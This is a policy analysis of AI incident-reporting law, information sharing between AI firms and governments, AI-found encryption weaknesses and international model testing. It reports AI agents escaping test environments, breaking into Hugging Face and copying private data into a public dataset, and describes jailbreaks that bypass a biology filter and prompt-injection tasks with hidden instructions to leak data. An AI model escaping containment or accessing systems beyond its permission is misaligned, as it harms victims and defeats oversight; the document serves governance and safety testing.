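In Europe, the developer can leave the root cause for a later report. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), it sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days. The first update would be due by 13 February. The thief can keep copying a stolen file forever, so it is hard to see how the developer could resolve the theft, and it would need to agree with the AI Office on when to stop sending updates. The Commission has published a form for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

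On Monday 1 February the developer learns that criminals used the stolen model to attack a hospital and that a patient died. California and New York now each require a report giving the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use. IRMI lists New York's requirements. The New York report is due on Thursday 4 February and the Californian one on Tuesday 16 February. If more patients are in immediate danger, California also requires the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

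Under the EU code, a firm normally has ten days to report a death, until 11 February. If the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted a hospital that counts as critical infrastructure, the firm has two days, until 3 February. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the two-day deadline applies even if the firm only reasonably suspects that its model caused the disruption.

These dates all assume that the developer knew on Monday that it had lost the weights, but real evidence is usually less clear. If staff saw a large, unexplained transfer on Monday and confirmed on Thursday that it contained the weights, the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours might still start on Monday, because they run from when the firm has facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief". Accounts of New York's law differ on whether reasonable belief is enough. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*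 describes the 72 hours as running from a determination that an incident has occurred. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes a duty to report whenever a developer reasonably believes one has. The difference matters because a firm largely controls when it makes a determination.

None of the deadlines starts at the time of the theft, so the thief could have had the model's weights for eight days by the time the first report reached Washington.

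The federal bill would let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports, so California's attorney general could learn in January of a theft that California law did not require anyone to report. These rules all require developers to report to officials, but none requires them to warn other AI companies that the same thief may target next.

A firm that builds a product on the model may have a separate duty to report serious incidents under Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems such as some medical and hiring tools. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance covers that duty but not developers' reports under Article 55. The firm and the model's developer could therefore each report the same accident under different instructions.

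### Does the AI Act cover a model that never went on sale?

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, the developer of a systemic-risk model must promptly report any serious incident to the AI Office. The Next Web points out that this duty begins when a developer places a model on the market, whereas an internal research model caused most of the damage at Hugging Face. Constantin reports that lawyers also rely on the Act's exemption for research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

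The research exemption lets developers experiment without treating every prototype as a product. A firm that expected an investigation after each bad test result might run fewer realistic tests.

Besides the internal model, the evaluation involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released (Lewis Silkin, 2026). OpenAI reports that Sol agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. If Sol was on the European market by then, the Commission can ask about a covered model, though not the one that did the most harm. One of Anthropic's three models was also an internal research model, so coverage could differ between incidents at the same company.

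According to Constantin, the AI Office is asking whether models run in environments that they cannot escape, as well as about late reporting. If a developer tests its released models on the same badly isolated systems as its research models, the Commission could find a security failing without first proving that the developer had to report the escape.

Incident reporting serves its purpose better if it covers unreleased models. Developers test these models with the filters off, before anyone knows what they can do, so an escape is most likely to surprise people at this stage. California's SB 53 avoids the European problem because it applies to frontier models whether or not the developer has released them, and its reporting form covers internal use. But the law loses most of that advantage by requiring an injury. Combining the two approaches, so that developers report incidents involving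 internal models even when nobody is injured, would have brought the Hugging Face breach to officials' attention without an argument over whether the model was on the market.

Meanwhile, fifteen American states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena. Investigators can obtain far more this way than from a short incident form, but they have to know about the incident first.

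### Near misses and late discoveries

OpenAI had a near miss in late May, when its agents reached the internet but, as far as anyone has reported, harmed no outsiders. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. Some people noticed the agents' messages in May, but different people led the response in July and did not know how much those messages mattered.

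OpenAI first needed an internal log of near misses that someone senior had to read. European rules push firms toward keeping such a log. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the signs leading up to an incident are often scattered, and firms may have lost or overwritten them by the time they learn of the incident. The Commission therefore wants developers to track relevant information continuously. Under the code, a developer's reports on an incident should eventually include any related patterns it has found, such as data on near misses.

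The American laws do not require reports on near misses, except where a model's deception reveals a higher risk. The first version of New York's RAISE Act was broader. According to Mondaq, it covered events that suggested a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting without a user's request. That might well have covered what OpenAI's agents did in May. Legislators replaced the text before it took effect.

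The Forum thinks that voluntary sharing is generally better for near misses, because a broad duty to report them could make firms less willing to give early warnings. This is probably right for observations that nobody yet understands, but less convincing when an agent escapes from its test environment, because firms have the least reason to volunteer near misses that make them look careless. California could ask firms to include a count of near misses, with a sentence or two on each serious one, in the summaries of internal-use risk that they already send it. Officials could then see whether escapes were becoming more common, and firms would not have to report each one within 72 hours.

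A duty that starts with discovery also gives a firm a reason not to look. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and that period never starts for a developer that never reads its test records. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partner could have reviewed their transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. "Reasonable belief" is a somewhat better standard, because a firm that has the facts cannot delay by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion. But the duty still starts only once the firm learns the facts, and the FRONTIER Act does not specify whether that happens when one engineer sees an alert or only when a manager does.

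The EU code makes it harder for developers to remain unaware of incidents. They must monitor outside sources, such as the press, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a way to report problems. A legislature could go further and count the reporting deadline from when a competent developer would have noticed the incident. But Anthropic found its break-ins by searching old records, even though no victim had complained. If old incidents brought automatic fines, other companies would have a reason not to search theirs. Regulators would do better to punish firms that fail to monitor, and be lenient with those that search for incidents and promptly report what they find.

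### Protecting those who report

Developers worry about what happens to a report after they file it. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests. The FRONTIER Act would limit federal access to staff with a specific need to know, but state attorneys general who opted in would also receive the reports and could sue over violations of the same reporting rules. Neither text's reporting section bars using a report against the firm in a lawsuit. A developer's lawyers will therefore edit each report as if an opponent would read it, and they will probably first cut any admission that staff had seen warnings.

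The law could bar plaintiffs from using a firm's incident report as evidence but let them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. Regulators could still use the report to enforce the reporting rules. Firms would then risk little by reporting frankly, and victims' claims would be only slightly weaker. Full immunity would go too far, because a company whose systems an AI agent has wrecked should be able to claim compensation.

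Employees need protection because they may see an incident that managers prefer not to report. California exempts employees' reports from public-records requests, and the EU code includes whistleblower protections, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Victims and other members of the public can report incidents under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act. The Californian office and the federal Under Secretary must review developers' reports but only "may" review reports from the public. Several days before OpenAI linked the breach at Hugging Face to its own agents, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it. If Hugging Face had reported the attack then, officials could have left the report unread until OpenAI's arrived. Requiring officials to at least read any report from an organisation that says an AI system broke into its computers would add very little work.

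Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to go further and require public records of what engineers asked their agents to do and what the agents did. Those records would help other victims and researchers a great deal, but they could also contain working attack methods and the victims' passwords. It would be sensible to give investigators the full record and publish an edited one. Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript and held back the rest to protect the affected organisations.

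### Too many reports, or too few

The Forum warns that broad definitions could bury serious incidents under trivial ones, and that vague definitions lead companies to report different things. For example, if six developers each filed 300 anomaly reports a month, and three analysts could each read ten a day, the analysts would read about 600 of the 1,800 in 20 working days. Unless they could sort the reports quickly, a dangerous one would have roughly a one-in-three chance of being read that month.

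For now, though, American definitions exclude far more incidents than they cover. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI (2025)* lists AI-assisted harms that include a $25.6 million scam and the accidental deletion of all of a company's code. Both fall far below the threshold for catastrophic risk, and the summer's break-ins appear to as well.

The FRONTIER Act's definition would be a clear improvement. Thefts of frontier weights should be rare enough for an agency to review every case. The phrase "unauthorized access" is probably too broad, since it could cover an employee who only opens a weights file without permission. The Under Secretary could use a very short form for such cases, leaving analysts more time for copying, tampering and outside intrusions.

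Three narrower federal proposals focus on collecting incident reports. H.R. 9333, summarised in House Science Committee Republicans' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, would have NIST run a voluntary programme and a national database for flaws and failures in AI systems. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, dates from 25 June. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), would let companies, public bodies and researchers report confirmed or suspected incidents to NIST in confidence. It covers any event that materially increases the risk to life, health, property or the environment, which would include many near misses. NIST would publish a database that hid the identity of those affected unless they agreed to be named, and it would have to consult the developer before publishing a safety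 incident. The bill also exempts submissions from disclosure laws and preserves trade-secret protection. Warner's database could gather the smaller harms and early warnings that SB 53 leaves out, but because reporting would be voluntary, a developer could still choose not to disclose an escaped agent.

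## Sharing findings between firms while protecting secrets

No incident law requires a developer to warn its rivals, so warnings between firms depend on arrangements the firms make themselves. The main arrangement is a voluntary agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025.

### The Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum has tried out the agreement among six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share three kinds of finding:

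- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security. One example is a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's refusals.
- **Threats** are attempts to steal or tamper with a model, including who is behind them and what traces they leave.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons, hacking, or acting without human direction.

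A company that receives a finding may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving its filters, designing evaluations or preparing for incidents. If Anthropic warned Google about a jailbreak, Google could train Gemini to resist it, but could not use the same material to make Gemini more capable. This rule is hardest to apply to findings about capabilities of concern, because once a firm's researchers learn that a rival's model can do something new, they cannot forget that it is possible.

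Little is known about how much the members share. In its brief, the Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" in the first year, but it gives no examples and doesn't say how many warnings were shared. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, confirmed in testimony that the Forum runs a private channel for capabilities, vulnerabilities and threat intelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which grades developers on safety, found it unclear how the agreement is implemented and used. It also found no public evidence that xAI, which is outside the group, systematically shares such information with other companies. The Forum could publish a yearly count of warnings in each category without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

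Firms can also test each other's models. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety evaluations on the other's publicly available models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Such tests can reveal problems that a developer's own tests missed, and neither firm has to explain how it built its model. But tests of public models can't find problems before those models are released.

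### Why rivals hesitate

Competition law restricts agreements between rivals that reduce competition, and courts can treat an exchange of commercially sensitive information as part of one. Sharing a warning about a jailbreak carries little legal risk, but if a firm tells its rivals that a worrying biology result will delay its next model until June, they learn when they will face a new competing model. If all six firms then agreed to delay, a regulator could treat this as an agreement to restrict supply, even if they did it for safety. The Forum says it designed its system to comply with antitrust law, and its three categories do not include prices or launch dates.

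Sharing findings can expose trade secrets. For example, explaining why a filter failed can reveal how the filter works. A company can also lose legal protection for a secret if it shares the secret with someone who has no duty to keep it confidential.

A warning can expose the sender to liability because, like an incident report, it records what the sender knew. It can also leave the recipient worse off than if it had not been told, because the recipient must then explain any delay in acting. The Forum acknowledges that sharing loses its value quickly if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm.

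The last worry is that someone will learn the dangerous method from a warning. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients (1 − 0.99^10) and about 70% with 120, such as twenty people at each of six firms.

### What the 2015 Act protects

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of these obstacles for information about cyber threats. It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with each other and with government, and shields them from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules. It also contains an antitrust exemption, exempts what companies give the government from freedom-of-information disclosure, and preserves trade-secret protection. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat.

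The Act lapsed on 1 October 2025, and Congress then revived it through temporary extensions, the latest of which ran to 30 September 2026. Unless Congress has renewed it again, it no longer covers new warnings. The White House cited the Act in October when it withheld records about its testing framework, but this does not show that Congress renewed it. The Act still protects information from before its expiry, and the messages in those records ended on 17 September.

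Even when in force, the Act covers only part of what AI developers need to share. Its definitions concern attacks on computer systems and the information in them, which gives roughly these results:

| Finding | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| Traces left by a group trying to steal model weights | Yes |
| A security flaw in the software that runs a model | Yes |
| A weakness in widely used encryption | Probably |
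| A jailbreak that produces help with a pathogen | Doubtful, because the danger is not to a computer system |
| A test showing that a model helps novices make a weapon | Almost certainly not |

The Act therefore suits the Forum's threats category best and its capabilities category worst. Congress could close this gap by extending the Act's protection to narrowly defined AI safety findings when it next renews the law. The law should still protect firms only for sharing information, and should not excuse a firm that learns of a danger and does nothing.

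### The clearinghouse for software flaws

Executive Order 14409 created a channel for sharing findings about software flaws. The order gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days from 2 June 2026 to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate scanning for flaws so that teams do not duplicate or disrupt each other's work. It is also meant to confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first, and help distribute the patches.

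The clearinghouse could be very useful if AI models find flaws faster than software companies can fix them. If models find 2,000 flaws in a month and maintainers can fix only 300, someone has to choose which 300 to fix. But the order does not require the clearinghouse to publish its results, so outsiders have no regular way to judge what it has achieved. The order also gives it no role in findings that a software patch cannot fix, such as a model's skill in biology.

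### A procedure for one dangerous finding

A firm that discovers something dangerous can decide what to share in five steps.

1. **Sort the content by sensitivity.** Separate the fact that a problem exists, the fix, the method, and any trade secrets. One document often contains all four.
2. **Choose the smallest useful audience.** Include only people who can fix the problem or protect others from it.
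3. **Share the fix before the method.** Many recipients can block an attack without knowing how to carry it out. A fix can still give clues, so it should also go to a limited group at first.
4. **Set a date for wider release.** Without one, temporary secrecy tends to become permanent.
5. **Keep a record.** Note who received what and when, and why the firm withheld the rest.

In a hypothetical case, a developer's testers find on Monday 1 February 2027 that a certain style of questioning gets past their model's biology filter in 30 of 100 attempts. They find that the same style also works on two rivals' products when they try it with a harmless substitute topic. They divide the finding as follows.

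| Content | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| A bypass exists, and which products it affects | Security leads at the two rivals; CAISI | 1 February |
| A filter update that blocks it | The same people, then the other Forum members | 3 February |
| The questioning method | Two named engineers at each affected rival | 4 February, if the update is not enough |
| The dangerous answers the model gave | Government biologists with clearance | Once a secure channel is ready |
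| How the developer built its own filter | Nobody outside | – |
| The failure rate and the general lesson | The public | 3 May |

One rival fixes its product within a week. The other asks for more time and explains why, so the developer gives it another 30 days. If it had not replied, the developer would have kept the original disclosure date, since otherwise any firm could keep a flaw secret by ignoring the report. If criminals started using the bypass in March, the developer would warn the public at once, without describing the method.

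The testers then find that the bypass also works on an open-weight model. Nobody can update every copy of that model, so there will never be a date by which everyone is safe. The developer should still publish the failure rate and the general lesson on time, but keep the method restricted and review the restriction every six months.

### Weaknesses in encryption

A much harder case became public in December 2026. AI companies had begun to find weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind encryption, which protects online banking, private messages and government networks. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve.

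In July, Anthropic published earlier findings in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described attacks on one newer signature scheme and on a reduced version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Firms shared more sensitive findings privately. VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reported that, in conversations that began in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption.

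OpenAI also restricted the work internally. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Chen wanted any such work limited to people who needed to know.

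On 30 November, Anthropic published research on a theoretical attack against newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*, 2026). Two days later, the government announced that American companies had disclosed other discoveries, which affected some encryption already in use. The NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office said in a joint statement that these discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA called them "a significant threat" in a separate notice the same day (*Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always*, from The Rupture Brief, 2026).

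Both statements could be true, since a serious danger doesn't have to be immediate. But readers had no way to tell how worried to be. Caputo and colleagues report that cryptocurrencies plunged and even security experts struggled to judge the threat. The agencies could have avoided much of this by agreeing on one description of the severity before publishing.

### The reported request to pause

On 3 December the New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The agency reportedly wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. The NSA has since disputed these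 reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

The case for a pause is that a discovery can be stolen. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would take the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Encryption takes years to replace, so a stolen method could stay useful for a long time. The companies are also largely responsible for their own security. A small team gives spies fewer people and computers to target.

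Anthropic and OpenAI answered some of the public's questions in a joint statement on 5 December. According to Anthropic (2026), researchers at the two companies found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models and promptly reported them to the government. The weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new standards for encryption that resists quantum computers.

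The companies did not announce a pause. They said they test for these abilities to learn what models can do before release and to give defenders time to act through early discovery. But they restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. Both plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

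The statement cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award. Goldwasser (2026) argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that researchers should be cautious about disclosing discoveries but should not slow discovery itself. People trust an encryption system because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so less testing would leave everyone less sure which systems are safe. She also argued that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies want to continue their research, so none of them is neutral, but their argument is still strong.

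Suppose it takes 18 months to replace a type of encryption, and a hostile state would find a weakness in it on its own in 24 months. If an American company finds the weakness now and warns everyone, defenders finish replacing the encryption six months before the state would have found the weakness. If spies steal the method after three months, they can use it for the 15 months until the replacement is finished. But if no company looks, defenders might not start until the hostile state attacks, and would then be exposed for at least 18 months. On these invented figures, looking for the weakness is better even if theft is certain.

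The case for researching new attacks on an encryption method is weaker once defenders have been warned that it is unsafe. A second attack gives spies something else to steal and is of little use to defenders unless it changes what they should replace first. Research on the replacement standards is more valuable because finding a flaw now could prevent a move to unsafe encryption. A narrow pause on research into new attacks against encryption that is already being replaced would therefore be reasonable, but a pause on all cryptography research would not.

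The companies and the government handled most of the disclosure sensibly. Defenders can adopt the new standards without knowing the attacks, so officials could recommend the fix and keep the methods secret. But the joint statement did not name the affected algorithms, which makes it harder for an organisation with thousands of systems to decide which to replace first. The government could give that information confidentially to hospitals, banks and utilities. The statement also did not set a date for telling independent cryptographers more. A review in late 2027, by which time the companies expect to have moved their own systems, would be a sensible start.

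The reported request could also discourage firms from disclosing findings in future. A company that tells the government about a dangerous ability may have to stop profitable research, while a rival that keeps quiet can carry on. Officials could reduce the incentive to keep quiet by limiting any pause to a stated period and applying it to every firm doing similar work, including those that reported nothing.

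## Sharing evidence between countries

Anthropic and OpenAI shared their encryption findings with the American government, although people in every country depend on encryption. Before a model launches, officials in most other countries know mainly what the developer and its home government choose to tell them about it.

### What one state can give another

A test method is the easiest thing to share, because the state that wrote it can keep using it and the method reveals nothing about any company's model. The main danger is that the questions spread into training data, which would make the test unreliable for everyone.

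Results are harder to share because they contain a developer's secrets. A government that tested a model in confidence needs the developer's consent before sending the scores abroad. Detailed hacking results also show a foreign agency how good the sender's testers are.

A warning about an incident can contain the same secrets, and it has to arrive quickly, often before anyone knows the cause. The sender may have to admit that a company it supervises broke into someone else's computers, or describe a flaw that nobody has fixed. Many governments also have few warnings to pass on. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30%, so at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses. The United States may soon receive more warnings. On 9 October President Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report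 security incidents involving their models, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

Access to an unreleased model is the hardest kind of evidence to share because it gives the other state the capability being tested. Foreign testers can use a strong hacking model as a weapon when its safeguards are off, and whoever grants access cannot take back what the testers learn.

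### The Hiroshima reports

The broadest exchange so far covers company practices but not test results. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, launched the Hiroshima AI Process at its May 2023 summit and adopted a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that December. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a reporting framework in which companies describe how they follow the code. Companies answer 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects including risk testing, security, incident management and labels for AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes their answers.

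*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution, reviews the first reporting cycle. By late November 2025, 24 organisations had reported, including nine from Japan, seven from the United States, and two each from Canada and Germany. A few other countries, such as Israel and South Korea, had one each. Many of the organisations had never trained a frontier model, since the group included telecoms operators, consultancies and three firms with fewer than ten employees. TELUS Digital marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

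The researchers found that writing the reports helped companies find gaps and settle who was responsible for what. Outsiders benefited less from the reports. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about a model. Reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Most did not clearly separate what the company already did from what it planned, and few gave figures such as error rates.

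Part of the problem is that many questions ask whether an organisation does something, so a company can truthfully answer yes and add a paragraph about its policy. If one developer reports that it "conducts regular red-teaming" and another that it "engages external experts", an official cannot tell which tests more thoroughly. Some model developers, which could have given the most detail, mostly pointed to their own system cards and policies. A foreign official would probably learn little from such a report beyond what is already on the company's website.

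Bogen and colleagues recommend guidance for each type of company, some quantitative questions, and a note of which parts an independent auditor has checked. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one contributor to the study has since joined Amazon's cloud business, but the study is fairly blunt about large companies' answers. Even a few numbers would help, such as how many of a developer's new models outsiders tested before release.

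Eligibility is also limited to companies based in countries that belong to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that have adopted the OECD's AI recommendation. This excludes companies from 13 countries that support the Hiroshima process, including Kenya, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. It also appears to exclude Chinese developers.

### The institutes' network and its joint tests

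Government testers formed their own group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The members met in Seoul in July 2026, where they compared tools and discussed the difficulties of testing agents, and completed their first guidance on best practice.

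AI safety institutes have published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a trial run on one foundation model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) calls it a "proof-of-concept". The second, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), examined whether safeguards hold up in languages such as Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Joint work suits this question because few institutes have staff who can judge a refusal in all of these languages.

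The third exercise covered AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one led by Britain on hacking and one led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. For the Singaporean strand, the institutes assembled 79 fraud tasks and 79 leak tasks, mostly from public collections. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, while in others the request was innocent but a file contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. The tools were simulated, so the agents could not transfer real money.

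Members translated the tasks from English into eight other languages, and Singapore ran them on two agents. Two other models and human annotators then judged whether each agent had behaved safely. If every task ran once in every language on both agents, there were 2,844 records to check, a lot of work for one institute.

The scoring shows how hard it is to agree on a common measure. An agent failed if it refused a harmless task, so the score reflects usefulness as well as safety. The pass rate is also calculated over all runs, including those that broke down and could not be judged, so agents will look less safe in languages where the software breaks down more often. Suppose ten of 100 runs in Telugu break down and the agent handles 72 of the other 90 safely. Its pass rate is 72%, although it behaved safely in 80% of the runs that people could assess.

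Seah and colleagues emphasise methods over scores, and identify the agents only as a larger closed model, "Model A", and a smaller open one, "Model B". That is reasonable for a method still in development. The exercise improved members' ability to test, but it gave them no evidence about a named frontier model, so officials cannot use the report to judge whether a particular product is safe.

Members' roles were also unequal. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks and the tools for them, and its staff translated and annotated tests in Kiswahili. But Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026) found no record that Kenya ran a model in any of the three exercises, whereas the institutes that led each exercise did. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the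 third-joint testing exercise* (2025), but Adan and colleagues class it as having run tests that others designed.

They acknowledge that Kenya may have been able to repeat the evaluation even though the work was divided this way. But under this arrangement, a country can contribute for years without gaining the computers, model access and experience to run its own test. Rotating the job of running the models would easily fix part of this problem, at least for open-weight models, because no developer has to agree.

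The United States helped lead the first exercise but was absent from the third. It is still a member, and its participation matters more than any other country's because its government can influence who sees the leading closed models.

### The American request to test first

Events in 2026 showed how much other countries' access to frontier models depends on the US government. In May, European governments were asking for models like Anthropic's Mythos to run their own security tests, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). The export controls that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, officials allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies to use Mythos 5 again, O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Officials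 had lifted the remaining restrictions by 1 July, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

AISI tested Mythos 5 that month, but in September Anthropic gave the next version, Mythos 5.1, only to American organisations. It was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

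On 24 September Politico revealed a broader policy, as Stan recounts in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. A senior American official said the government made the request because it wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, and because "they're American companies".

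The security reason is partly valid. If a model can find thousands of unknown flaws in common software, everyone with early access can use it to find ways into American networks, and each additional tester is another place the model could leak from. But the argument applies mainly to hacking. An early British result on biology, or on whether a model deceives its operators, doesn't help anyone break into American computers. Britain also runs much of the same software and has the same reason to want the flaws fixed.

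An ally that has to wait for American agencies to finish testing a model mostly loses time. Suppose a developer gives the model to American agencies 30 days before its trusted partners, and releases it to the public 14 days after the partners get it. AISI would have 44 days before launch if it started alongside the Americans, but only 14 if it had to wait for them to finish, which may be too short for a hard test of an agent.

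The United States would lose something too. If American testers find 70% of a model's serious problems and British testers independently find 70%, together they find 91%. In practice they would miss some of the same problems, so the gain would be smaller. It is also odd to give the better-funded team, AISI, less time. A short, fixed head start for cyber tests alone, with all other tests run in parallel, would address most of the American concern.

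On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request, so American developers could again give AISI early access. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to The Straits Times. The British government was meanwhile preparing to push for tougher AI security measures and international regulation (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security*). Public reports do not make clear which new models AISI has tested before release since then. An informal request stopped AISI's access in September and another could do so again, so Britain would be safer with a written agreement on when, and for how long, Washington may have first access.

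### Hungary's proposal

Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), although few details are public.

A resident team could learn things that no filing contains. Martino Lena points out that many findings depend on judgement calls that look technical. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks it refused. This is a cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it. Another developer might count refusals as failures and report a much lower score. A resident official could ask about such choices while staff were still making them.

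Anthropic's commitment to host embedded outside evaluators makes the idea more plausible. But the AI Office's testing power covers access to a model, not placing staff in a developer's office, so the EU would probably need the firms' consent or a new law. Most of the offices are in the United States, and an administration that objected to British testers might well object to European ones. Staffing is also a problem, because placing three people at each of ten developers would take 30 of the 36 staff in the AI Office's enforcement unit.

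### China's filings and proposals

China's best-known filing requirement comes from its interim measures on generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. A company whose public service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The measures do not apply to models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China, so they leave a gap on internal use, as the European rules do. The assessment also focuses on the content a service produces, including on political subjects. Chinese regulators therefore receive documents that American regulators do not, but these may not contain evidence about weapons or loss of control, and there is no public sign that China shares them with other governments.

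The November 2026 report by Qiao and colleagues goes further than these rules. It proposes that countries work together on five things:

- safety evaluations whose results others can compare and review;
- checks on whether developers keep their safety commitments;
- incident reporting and joint responses;
- oversight of agents and open models;
- tools and training for countries with little capacity of their own.

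Most of this would be familiar to members of the institutes' network, which China has not joined. The report's contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax as well as European researchers, and one of its three leaders is at Cambridge. So Chinese companies and Western academics can agree on what evidence they would like to see. But the report does not represent any government's position, and it leaves out military uses, which rival states most want to know about.

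There is much less official exchange. Axios reported in May that AI was likely to be on the agenda for President Trump's trip to Beijing, but no public arrangement for sharing test results seems to have followed. American officials can still learn a fair amount because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models and CAISI tests them. Chinese officials cannot do the same with a closed American model. The two countries could begin modestly by jointly testing an open-weight model. Neither would have to reveal a secret model, and they could at least find out whether they get the same score.

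### Should governments collect reports early?

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments should begin gathering evidence on AI capabilities and hardware before they know whether they will need it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of the most dangerous systems. The paper examines what could prevent governments from imposing a halt later, but does not call for one now. Many of the obstacles are hard or impossible to reverse, so a new law will come too late if chips have already spread to thousands of unrecorded sites or a dangerous model's weights have leaked.

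Barnett wants developers to report capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, with whistleblower protections and perhaps inspectors who work permanently at a company. States would also look for stockpiles of AI chips at home and abroad.

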